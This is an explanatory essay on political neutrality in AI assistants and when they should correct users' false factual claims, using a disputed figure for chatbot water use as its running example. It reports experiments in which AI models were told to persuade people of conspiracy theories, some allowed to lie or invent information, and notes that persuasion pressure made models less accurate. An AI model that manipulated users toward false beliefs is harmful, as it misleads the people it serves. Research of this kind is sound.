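When the evidence clearly favours one side of a factual dispute, a neutral assistant should say so to everyone who asks. Giving both positions equal space would mislead users, and an answer that both sides like equally may still be wrong. Balance makes more sense for the questions of value that often accompany factual ones. Published tests of political slant mostly cover those questions, and their results differ on which assistants lean the most.

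### Three common definitions

The evidence is clearly against the claim, for example, that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. Whether people ought to use chatbots is a separate question that no figure for water use can settle. A good definition of neutrality should let an assistant reject the claim without telling the user whether to use chatbots.

One definition of neutrality is equal treatment of mirrored requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for this with pairs of prompts written from opposing political perspectives. An AI grader checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

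Whether an accurate assistant passes a test of equal treatment on the bottle claim depends on which requests the tester compares. If the abstainer and the engineer ask the same question, equal treatment means giving them the same answer, so an accurate answer passes. But if one user asks for an essay arguing that a prompt uses a bottle of water, and another asks for an essay arguing that it uses far less, the assistant could make the two equally strong only by inventing evidence for the bottle claim or withholding evidence against it. The assistant can help both users, but the essay defending the bottle claim should be weaker.

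Another definition of a neutral answer is one that leaves out the assistant's own opinions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. This definition works well for the question of whether to use chatbots. For the bottle claim, it works only if "that figure is far too high" counts as a fact, because an assistant that treats it as an opinion can say only that people disagree.

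A third definition of neutrality is faithfulness to the evidence, which gives the right result for the bottle claim but no guidance on values. The definition also has to cover which facts the assistant selects, because an assistant can mislead users with only true facts, as Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*.

### Equal approval from both sides

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a fourth definition, which he calls maximum equal approval. Under it, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if as many people as possible on each side approve of it and approval is equally high on both sides.

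In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for choosing a neutral answer. People on each side rate several possible answers, and the researchers average each side's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. Of the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' average ratings.

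The invented ratings below show what could happen with the bottle claim.

| Answer | Approval from people who believe the claim | Approval from people who doubt it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, about a bottle." | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "No, that figure is far too high." | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| "Some experts say a bottle, others much less." | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

The procedure picks the vague answer, which is the least informative of the three. Suppose someone adds a fourth answer explaining that the figure came from a newspaper estimate whose author now calls it outdated. If believers rate this answer 0.68 and doubters rate it 0.70, both ratings are higher than those for the vague answer, so the procedure picks the new one instead. Maximum equal approval can therefore select an accurate answer, but only if the people who are wrong like it about as much as an evasive one.

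Stray and colleagues tested their definition only on questions of value, such as whether to have a carbon tax. They discuss the objection that approval is not the same as truth, and reply that most real controversies mix facts with values. They also argue that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research.

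A further problem is deciding which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues would include a position if enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible. That is a democratic way to handle values, but if it were applied to facts, the answer would have to include a false claim whenever enough people believed it.

In one study, balanced AI answers to questions of value scored fairly well with both sides. The study asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging the trade-offs. The one-sided answers scored about 0.75 with people who agreed with them and below 0.5 with people who did not. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, and were rated the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues.

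Balanced answers reduced approval more on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

### False balance

The participant who rejected balance on school vouchers was talking about a policy. The same complaint can be correct when a factual question has a clear answer, and experiments show that balance misleads readers in such cases.

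In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave 327 people news articles about whether vaccines cause autism, which they do not. People who read an article with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts disagreed, than people who read other articles.

Stating how much evidence or expert opinion each side has may not be enough to correct a false impression of balance. In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler showed people exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed with each other. The comments made these participants see less agreement among the experts overall, and made them worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from those without one, even though they had the full count in front of them.

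A 2022 study of climate change by Megan Imundo and David Rapp had more encouraging results. Presenting both sides lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree, but a statement about the weight of the evidence reduced this effect. The two studies are compatible, since Koehler's shows only that a count of the experts on each side doesn't fully keep readers from being misled when two opponents get equal prominence.

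No experiment seems to have tested this with an AI assistant. The results suggest that an assistant should begin with what the evidence shows and mention the opposing claim to answer it, rather than write a paragraph for each side and then add a sentence saying that one side is right. The balanced format that worked well for Stray and colleagues therefore doesn't suit the bottle claim.

### The hostile media effect

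Even a fair answer may look biased to people on both sides. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In an experiment published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students the same American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut refugee camps by a militia allied with Israel. Pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable. Pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each group thought the coverage would turn neutral viewers against its own side.

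This can be rational. Someone who believes that nine-tenths of the evidence supports her side will see equal coverage as unfair, and she has a point if she is right about the evidence. But the students also disagreed about what the programmes contained, and their different views of the evidence don't explain that.

Because of this effect, complaints from both sides are not evidence of neutrality. If an assistant told everyone that a prompt used a third of a bottle of water, the figure would be wrong, even though the abstainer might call it too low and the engineer would call it far too high.

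It also complicates any test based on approval, because ratings depend on the readers as well as the answer. If both sides mark a fair answer down by the same amount, the gap between their ratings stays the same and Stray and colleagues' test still works. But if one side distrusts AI companies more, it will rate a fair answer lower, and a developer who tried to equalise approval would have to tilt the answer towards that side. The nearly equal ratings for the balanced answers suggest that this was not a large problem for American political issues in general, though it could be one for questions about AI itself.

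When the evidence favours one side, equal approval from both sides should make a developer a little suspicious. People tend to rate unwelcome evidence more harshly, so an accurate answer will probably be less popular with the side it contradicts. Approval still matters, because users who think an assistant is biased learn less from it. But it is safer to use approval to choose between accurate answers than to decide what is accurate.

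### How researchers measure slant

In the largest study of how users see political slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans in 2025 to compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The hostile media effect can't explain this agreement, because it predicts that Democrats would see the answers as biased against them. Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

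Later tests used other methods. For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models political questions from Westwood's study and limited each answer to 30 words. He then noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model.

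The largest test by number of texts is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The team collected 148,302 responses from six models before the Swedish election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays and social media posts, and worded each request in three ways, one meant to be neutral. Another AI model then classified each text by how far it supported the proposal.

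The table compares four developers across these tests. The tests mostly used different versions of each developer's models.

| Developer | Anthropic's even-handedness score | Liberal approval minus conservative approval (Stray and colleagues) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Schaul) | Proposals on which most texts were neutral, out of 107 (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
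| OpenAI | 89% | 0.12 | 80% | 77 |
| Google | 97% | 0.07 | 7% | 43 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 0.06 | 43% | 31 |
| xAI | 96% | 0.01 | 40% | 9 |

Among these four, OpenAI's models did worst on the first three measures and best on the last. The task probably explains much of the difference. A 30-word answer leaves little room for a second view, whereas the Swedish tasks allowed several hundred words. The politics and the language also differed. OpenAI and Google both told the Post they could not reproduce its findings of one-sided answers. A statement such as "ChatGPT leans left" therefore means little without a description of the task.

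xAI's small approval gap is not a sign of quality either. Both sides gave Grok's ordinary answers a rating of only about 0.6, and liberals rated every other developer's answers higher.

The Post's method also treats any one-sided answer as slanted, whatever the evidence. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources, which helped it look balanced.

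The Swedish study also has weaknesses. One of its "neutral" requests is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which asks for one side. That may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. An AI model classified the texts, and the planned check by human coders was not complete.

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The measure would also place a perfectly neutral model closest to whichever party took the fewest strong positions, so being closest to a party does not necessarily mean a model is biased towards it. Grok differed more clearly from the other models, with more conservative answers on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to +2, it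 scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03.

OpenAI's own test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in five ways from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and strongly worded liberal questions led to the most biased answers. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased.

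Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against OpenAI's GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of the pairs they compared for even-handedness. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed on 85%. Agreement shows that the graders apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria themselves could still be wrong.

These scores mostly don't measure whether the answers are true. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and checked the answers for accuracy. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An assistant whose errors favoured each side equally often could still get an excellent score for even-handedness.

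### What the rules say about facts and values

Developers' written rules distinguish facts from values better than their tests do. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from Claude, calls for reticence mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people don't welcome it.

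This fits poorly with a test that rewards giving equally strong evidence for both sides. If Anthropic included the bottle claim in its paired prompts, a model that followed the constitution could lose points for doing so.

TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the core idea of the objectivity section in OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". The words "reliable sources" allow ChatGPT to leave out a popular claim that no reliable source supports. OpenAI's test similarly penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and it does not count factual disagreement as dismissing the user.

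xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025. In July of that year, they told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The line did require evidence, but it encouraged claims from one political direction, and the instruction about the media told Grok in advance which sources to doubt.

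All of these rules require someone to decide which questions count as settled. For AI's footprint, the developer decides, and it has an interest in the answer. A company could call the low energy figure for a short chat settled and the harm from data centres contested. Paired prompts would not reveal this if the assistant gave every user the same answer, so outsiders need to check how the developer classifies each question.

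An order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires AI models bought by the US government to be truthful about facts and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

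The order applies only to federal purchases, but companies sell the same models to everyone. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the administration had not yet offered guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid government censorship. The order also looks less than neutral because it names only one side's ideas as an example of dogma. On a disputed fact, the requirement to be truthful should take priority, because a true statement can help one party without being partisan.

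### Is neutrality possible at all?

Many scholars think that no assistant can be politically neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a bare fact can sound like an endorsement. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, the user may think it approves of that share. The people who choose the data and training methods also inevitably bring in some of their own judgments.

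Fisher and colleagues think neutrality is worth approximating because it comes in degrees. They describe eight ways of approximating it, each with drawbacks. For example, an assistant can refuse to answer, which is fair but unhelpful. It can present all reasonable views, which risks giving weak ones too much credit. It can also answer and label its answer as biased, or give every user the same answer.

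Another of their eight methods gives each user a model that shares the user's leaning. This respects users' choices, but on factual questions it amounts to sycophancy, because the abstainer and the engineer would receive different accounts of the same evidence. Giving everyone the same answer avoids this problem. It also avoids the slight tilt towards a user's party that researchers found when ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations.

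The case against neutrality is strongest for values and for the choice of what to mention. An assistant asked about AI and the environment has to decide whether to begin with the impact of one short chat or with the pollution in Memphis, and either choice involves judgment. The case is much weaker for a specific claim. Rejecting the bottle figure helps the engineer's side of the argument, but the assistant would have to reject it whichever side that helped.

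## Should an assistant try to change a user's mind?

An assistant should tell users what the evidence shows, but it shouldn't keep arguing until they accept it. AI can now shift people's opinions more than champion debaters can, toward false claims as well as true ones. If a user asks whether a claim is true, the assistant should answer directly. If she only mentions the claim while asking for something else, the assistant should correct it once if something depends on the error.

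### Informing and persuading

Informing someone means giving her the evidence she needs to judge a claim, while persuading her means bringing her to a particular conclusion. If she understands the evidence and still disagrees, an attempt to inform her has succeeded but an attempt to persuade her has failed.

The methods also differ. An assistant informing the abstainer chooses facts because they bear on her question, including facts that support her side, while one persuading her chooses whichever facts are likely to change her mind. A rough test is whether a method would work just as well for a false claim. Pointing her to a source she can check works badly for a false claim, because the source may contradict it, but giving her thirty figures she has no time to check could work whether the claim is true or false.

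The user's request matters too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows persuasion on request. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites ChatGPT to change his mind, OpenAI wants it to argue for taxes, not to reply that it isn't there to convince him. But the *Model Spec* forbids ChatGPT from steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively.

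In the conspiracy experiments, an AI told only to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one told to persuade them, so the size of a belief change doesn't show whether an assistant was informing or persuading. An assistant that informs people well will change some minds, and there is nothing wrong with that.

### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant of a set position, then compared participants' opinions with a control group's.

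The models were also given one of eight strategies. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and moral reframing moved them less. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than half a point on average. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in the conversation, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

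But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In another test, the researchers generated at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

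The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pressed for more and more facts may run out of accurate ones. A developer who rewarded an assistant for changing minds could therefore unintentionally make it less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against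 it. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it gives rather than from eloquence.

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But the study can't show what years of regular conversations might do.

It also found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

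### Persuading people of false claims

The abilities that help an AI argue against conspiracy theories can also help it promote them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The AI's instructions allowed it to lie except where noted.

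| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The experiments had no control group, but earlier studies found little change among people who talked about something else. A seventh model, GPT-5.2, was instructed to promote the theory but mostly argued against it. Belief among the people assigned to that version fell by 14.0 points.

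The most useful result for developers is that instructing the AI to be accurate reduced its power to spread false beliefs by about two-thirds and had no detectable effect on its power to correct them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model started gathering accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But some people still became more convinced of it, because a model can choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion.

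Users' reactions give them little protection against being misled. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted their theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and it raised their trust in AI more. So neither an assistant's success at changing minds nor its popularity is evidence that it is right.

### The case for correcting people

False beliefs can lead people to act against their own aims. If the abstainer wants to reduce her environmental impact, believing the bottle figure leads her to put effort into something that makes very little difference. She may also pass the figure on to others. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after a conversation with an AI. After the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting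 it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. These were stated intentions about practice posts, but they suggest that correcting one person can affect what other people read.

Many false beliefs do no harm, however. If the abstainer avoids chatbots mainly because companies trained them on artists' work, she would still avoid them after learning that the bottle figure is wrong. The argument from harm therefore gives little reason to correct an error unless it affects a decision or spreads to other people.

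A user can also take an assistant's silence as agreement. Suppose she asks for help with a speech that includes the bottle figure, and the assistant polishes the sentence without comment. She could reasonably think the assistant had checked the figure. OpenAI considers it lying by omission when an assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

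The best reply to the claim that silence implies agreement is that it does so only when the listener expected an objection. People don't assume, for example, that a translator endorses the letter she translates. But assistants correct many errors without being asked, so users have some reason to expect correction. The more reliably an assistant corrects errors, the more its silence will seem like agreement.

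### The case against

One objection to trying to change a user's mind is that people have a right to form their own opinions, which OpenAI calls "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". But accurate information usually helps people decide for themselves. A user who gives something up to save water can pursue her own values better if she knows which of her habits use the most. That is a reason to inform her, but not to present claims faster than she can assess them.

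Scale is a more serious worry. A teacher who is wrong about water use misleads a class, while a popular assistant could give the same wrong answer to millions of people and make their opinions more alike. The researchers who compared AI with debaters warn that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models argue for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for not training models to obey instructions according to the company's own view of what is good for society. Doing so would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

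Yet leaving a false figure uncorrected in a million conversations is also a policy with large effects. The objection does justify limiting the assistant's influence to matters of fact and showing users how to check what it tells them.

Assistants also make mistakes, and users tend to believe mistaken fact-checks too. A wrong correction that the user didn't request is especially harmful, because it can replace a true belief the user had no plan to question. At the end of their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told the people whose belief had risen that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers knew which claims were false and corrected them immediately, which an assistant unaware of its own error can't do. An assistant should therefore be more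 confident before volunteering a correction than before answering a question, where it can explain its doubts at length.

Finally, the assistant's maker may profit from correcting the abstainer. The Model Spec also asks ChatGPT to draw inspiration from how technology has "consistently created more opportunities", which is closer to the engineer's outlook than to the abstainer's. It adds, however, that optimism doesn't require a cheerful spin. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue.

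Users can't easily verify such a commitment, but a conflict of interest doesn't make a correct figure wrong, and keeping quiet can also serve the maker. If the engineer runs coding agents all day but says his AI use is negligible because a query takes 0.3 Wh, an assistant that doesn't correct him is also protecting its maker. The assistant should use the same threshold for correcting both users. Testers can check this by putting equally serious errors from each side into paired prompts and counting how often the assistant volunteers a correction.

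Together, these objections make a strong case against persuasion that nobody asked for. They are much weaker against a short, accurate correction if the assistant is confident and the error matters.

### When the user asks whether the claim is true

If the abstainer asks whether each prompt really uses a bottle of water, the assistant should begin by answering that question. Respect for her autonomy is little reason to withhold the answer, since she chose to ask for it. The assistant is more likely to fail her by being vague. Where there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI tells its models to answer without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", but also without trying to persuade the user.

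If the engineer writes that AI's footprint is trivial and challenges the assistant to change his mind, the assistant can argue against him as strongly as the evidence allows, but it should use only accurate claims. Because accurate claims can still mislead, it should also tell him that he is reading one side's case and offer to present the other.

### When the user relies on the claim for something else

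Suppose the abstainer asks for help with a leaflet against a proposed data centre, and her notes say that each prompt uses a bottle of water. This is the clearest case for an unrequested correction, because her neighbours may read the figure and the company's supporters may use it to discredit her.

OpenAI gives a close parallel from programming, in which a user asks ChatGPT to add labels to code that contains a likely bug. OpenAI recommends that ChatGPT add the labels and tell the user about the bug without fixing it. The general rule is that an assistant shouldn't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, but may warn her that they need changes.

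If the abstainer wants her own draft edited, the assistant should likewise leave the sentence in, briefly explain what is wrong with the figure and offer a better one. Silently changing the number would be a mistake even if the new one were right, because she would be publishing a claim she hadn't chosen and might be unable to defend.

If the assistant writes the leaflet from scratch, however, it is choosing the words, so it should leave out the bottle figure, tell her why and use better-supported facts. It shouldn't weaken her argument. The pollution in Memphis and the forecasts of electricity demand are good material for a critic, and an assistant that corrected her figure without mentioning them would be helping the other side.

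If she still insists on the figure, the assistant could offer a sentence saying that a newspaper published the estimate in 2024 and that its author now calls it outdated. It should decline to present the figure as established fact to readers who can't see the warning it gave her. The assistant should treat the engineer the same way if he wants a slide for his managers that uses the 0.3 Wh figure to describe a team of coding agents.

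An assistant cannot always include a warning. When another program will process the output, OpenAI wants the assistant to make the edit without comment, because extra text could break the program. Whoever built that program is then responsible for checking.

### When the user mentions the claim in passing

Suppose the abstainer writes, "I know every prompt uses a bottle of water, so I'll be quick. How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" The assistant should answer the question about the carpet first. It could then add one sentence saying that a short reply uses far less than a bottle. This is worth adding because the belief is affecting what she does, and the assistant can be confident that a bottle is far too high an estimate.

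In other conversations, the assistant should leave the remark uncorrected. If the user mentions the figure while describing a painful argument with her sister, correcting it would look like taking the sister's side. The assistant can return to it if she later asks who was right or wants to use the figure again.

Developers' guidance on this has become more detailed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a broader aim, "Seek the truth together", and says models should help users make their own best decisions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells models to assume that users want to learn and seek the truth in the long run, so gently correcting factual errors can serve them even when they haven't asked.

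In that version's example, a user asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" OpenAI recommends giving the scientific consensus in a single sentence, then asking why the user asks. It rejects a reply that begins by apologising for being unable to endorse the claim. This is good advice on tone, but the user has practically invited the assistant to agree, so the example is less useful for handling a remark made in passing in a question about carpets. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

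OpenAI's advice on live video is a better guide to when an assistant should interrupt. Under that advice, the assistant should say nothing when a user steps away from a pan on a lit stove, but speak up if dark smoke starts to rise. Most false remarks are far less urgent than a fire, but the case for interrupting to correct them also grows with the harm and with the assistant's confidence.

No published study seems to have tested how users react when an assistant corrects a passing remark. In the persuasion experiments, people had agreed to discuss the subject and were paid to do so. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some users a one-sentence correction and others none, then measuring their beliefs, their annoyance and whether they kept using the assistant. They should also ask the uncorrected users whether they thought the assistant agreed with them, to learn how often users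 take silence as agreement.

### When to stop

If a user has heard the evidence and still disagrees, the assistant should answer any new reason she gives. In OpenAI's flat-Earth example, the user next points out that the horizon looks flat. OpenAI recommends that the assistant agree that it does, explain that the Earth is too large for the curve to show from the ground, and mention that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts.

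If the user only repeats that the Earth is flat, the recommended reply is "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" The wording is rather breezy, but the assistant is right not to press the point. The user has given it no new reason to address, so it could only repeat itself or add more claims. In the experiments, AI was persuasive because it added claims, whether or not they were accurate.

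If the assistant stops arguing early, the user's beliefs will probably end up almost as accurate as if it had continued. In the conspiracy experiments, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation. The user may also need time to check a source or think the matter over without having to concede in front of the assistant.

An assistant can stop arguing without conceding the point. If the abstainer still believes the bottle figure, the assistant can acknowledge the disagreement and return to her original request. If she later asks for a calculation that depends on water use, the assistant should use the best available figure and briefly mention that it differs from hers.

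Some users ask the assistant to stop presenting the other side. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user says he doesn't want to hear both sides, and ChatGPT agrees to frame things from his perspective for the rest of the conversation. That is reasonable for a question such as whether to build a data centre. On a factual question, the assistant can agree to stop raising the subject, but it can't agree to treat a false figure as true.

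Sometimes the user and the assistant agree on the fact and still disagree. If the abstainer accepts the lower figure but still won't use chatbots, the assistant has nothing left to correct, and any further argument would be an attempt to win a customer.

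## How should a disputed number be put to an invested user?

An assistant should present a disputed number with its range, an explanation of what it counts, and a second figure that covers what the first leaves out, because a single well-chosen fact can shift opinions a long way. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. One group read a short text about the energy AI could save in buildings, another read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

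The control group's average rating was 8.5. The text about savings raised ratings by 20.5 points and the text about energy use lowered them by 29.4, leaving the two groups about 50 points apart. Attributing the figures to a scientist rather than a news article made little difference.

Both texts reported published estimates. The first said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. That has little to do with chatbots, yet its readers became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points on the same kind of scale. The second said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. This hypothetical calculation came from the 2023 paper in which Alex de Vries estimated 3 Wh per request, a figure that now looks about ten times too high. Readers of the second text expected to use chatbots less.

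Participants gave their ratings right after reading, so the effects may have faded, and some people may just have repeated what the text implied. Even so, an assistant that gave the engineer only the first text and the abstainer only the second could push their views much further apart while citing published research to both.

The same data can also give different impressions. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* (Bogard, West and Fox, 2026) reports an experiment in which 391 people saw how an unnamed country's wealth was distributed. 56% supported redistribution when the figures were each group's total wealth, and more than 70% did when they were averages within each group. Averages can make the same distribution sound much more unequal. If the richest tenth own three times as much as everyone else combined, the average member of that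 tenth owns 27 times as much as the average person outside it.

### Stating the uncertainty

Whether admitting uncertainty makes an invested user dismiss a figure seems to depend on how the assistant expresses it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

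On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range did not.

A later experiment used a more contested number, net migration from the European Union to Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. The words "estimated" and "around" did not reduce trust, but they also did not make people see the number as more uncertain. An assistant that says only "about 0.3 Wh" therefore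 probably does not convey that the figure is uncertain.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both.

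That range is about as wide, in relative terms, as the range of energy estimates for a short chatbot answer, roughly 0.2 to 0.6 Wh. Current estimates of water use differ by a factor of about 100, and neither team tested a range nearly that wide. A user who hears such a range may well, and justifiably, trust the figure less. The assistant can still explain that part of the gap comes from the system boundary, meaning what each estimate counts.

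An assistant can give a range without false precision by using round numbers. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, found that people who read round numbers in news stories later came closer to the exact values than people who had read the exact ones. "About 0.3 Wh" is therefore better than "0.31 Wh", as long as the range follows.

### Comparisons and how they slant

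Few people know what a watt-hour is. Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people for *From Perception to Action*. While 94.8% said they were at least somewhat aware of AI's energy use, 88.3% misjudged how much energy AI uses. Nearly a third were developers or engineers, so engineers may need a comparison as much as people who avoid AI do.

Comparisons help people understand numbers. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) reports three experiments, with more than 3,200 people, that added short comparisons to figures from news articles. The comparisons helped readers remember the figures, estimate ones they hadn't seen and spot errors. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of country sizes in which the benefits lasted up to six weeks.

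However, a comparison doesn't always influence people more than the plain figure does. In *Save A Tree or 6 kg of CO2?*, Mohanty, Filipowicz and colleagues (2023) asked 1,002 Americans to choose between ordinary and greener rides in an imaginary taxi app. Showing each ride's emissions in pounds of carbon dioxide multiplied the odds of choosing the greener one by 3.7, while showing everyday equivalents, such as trees or smartphone charges, multiplied them by 1.6. The study measured choices rather than understanding, but it is a reason to give the figure as well as the comparison.

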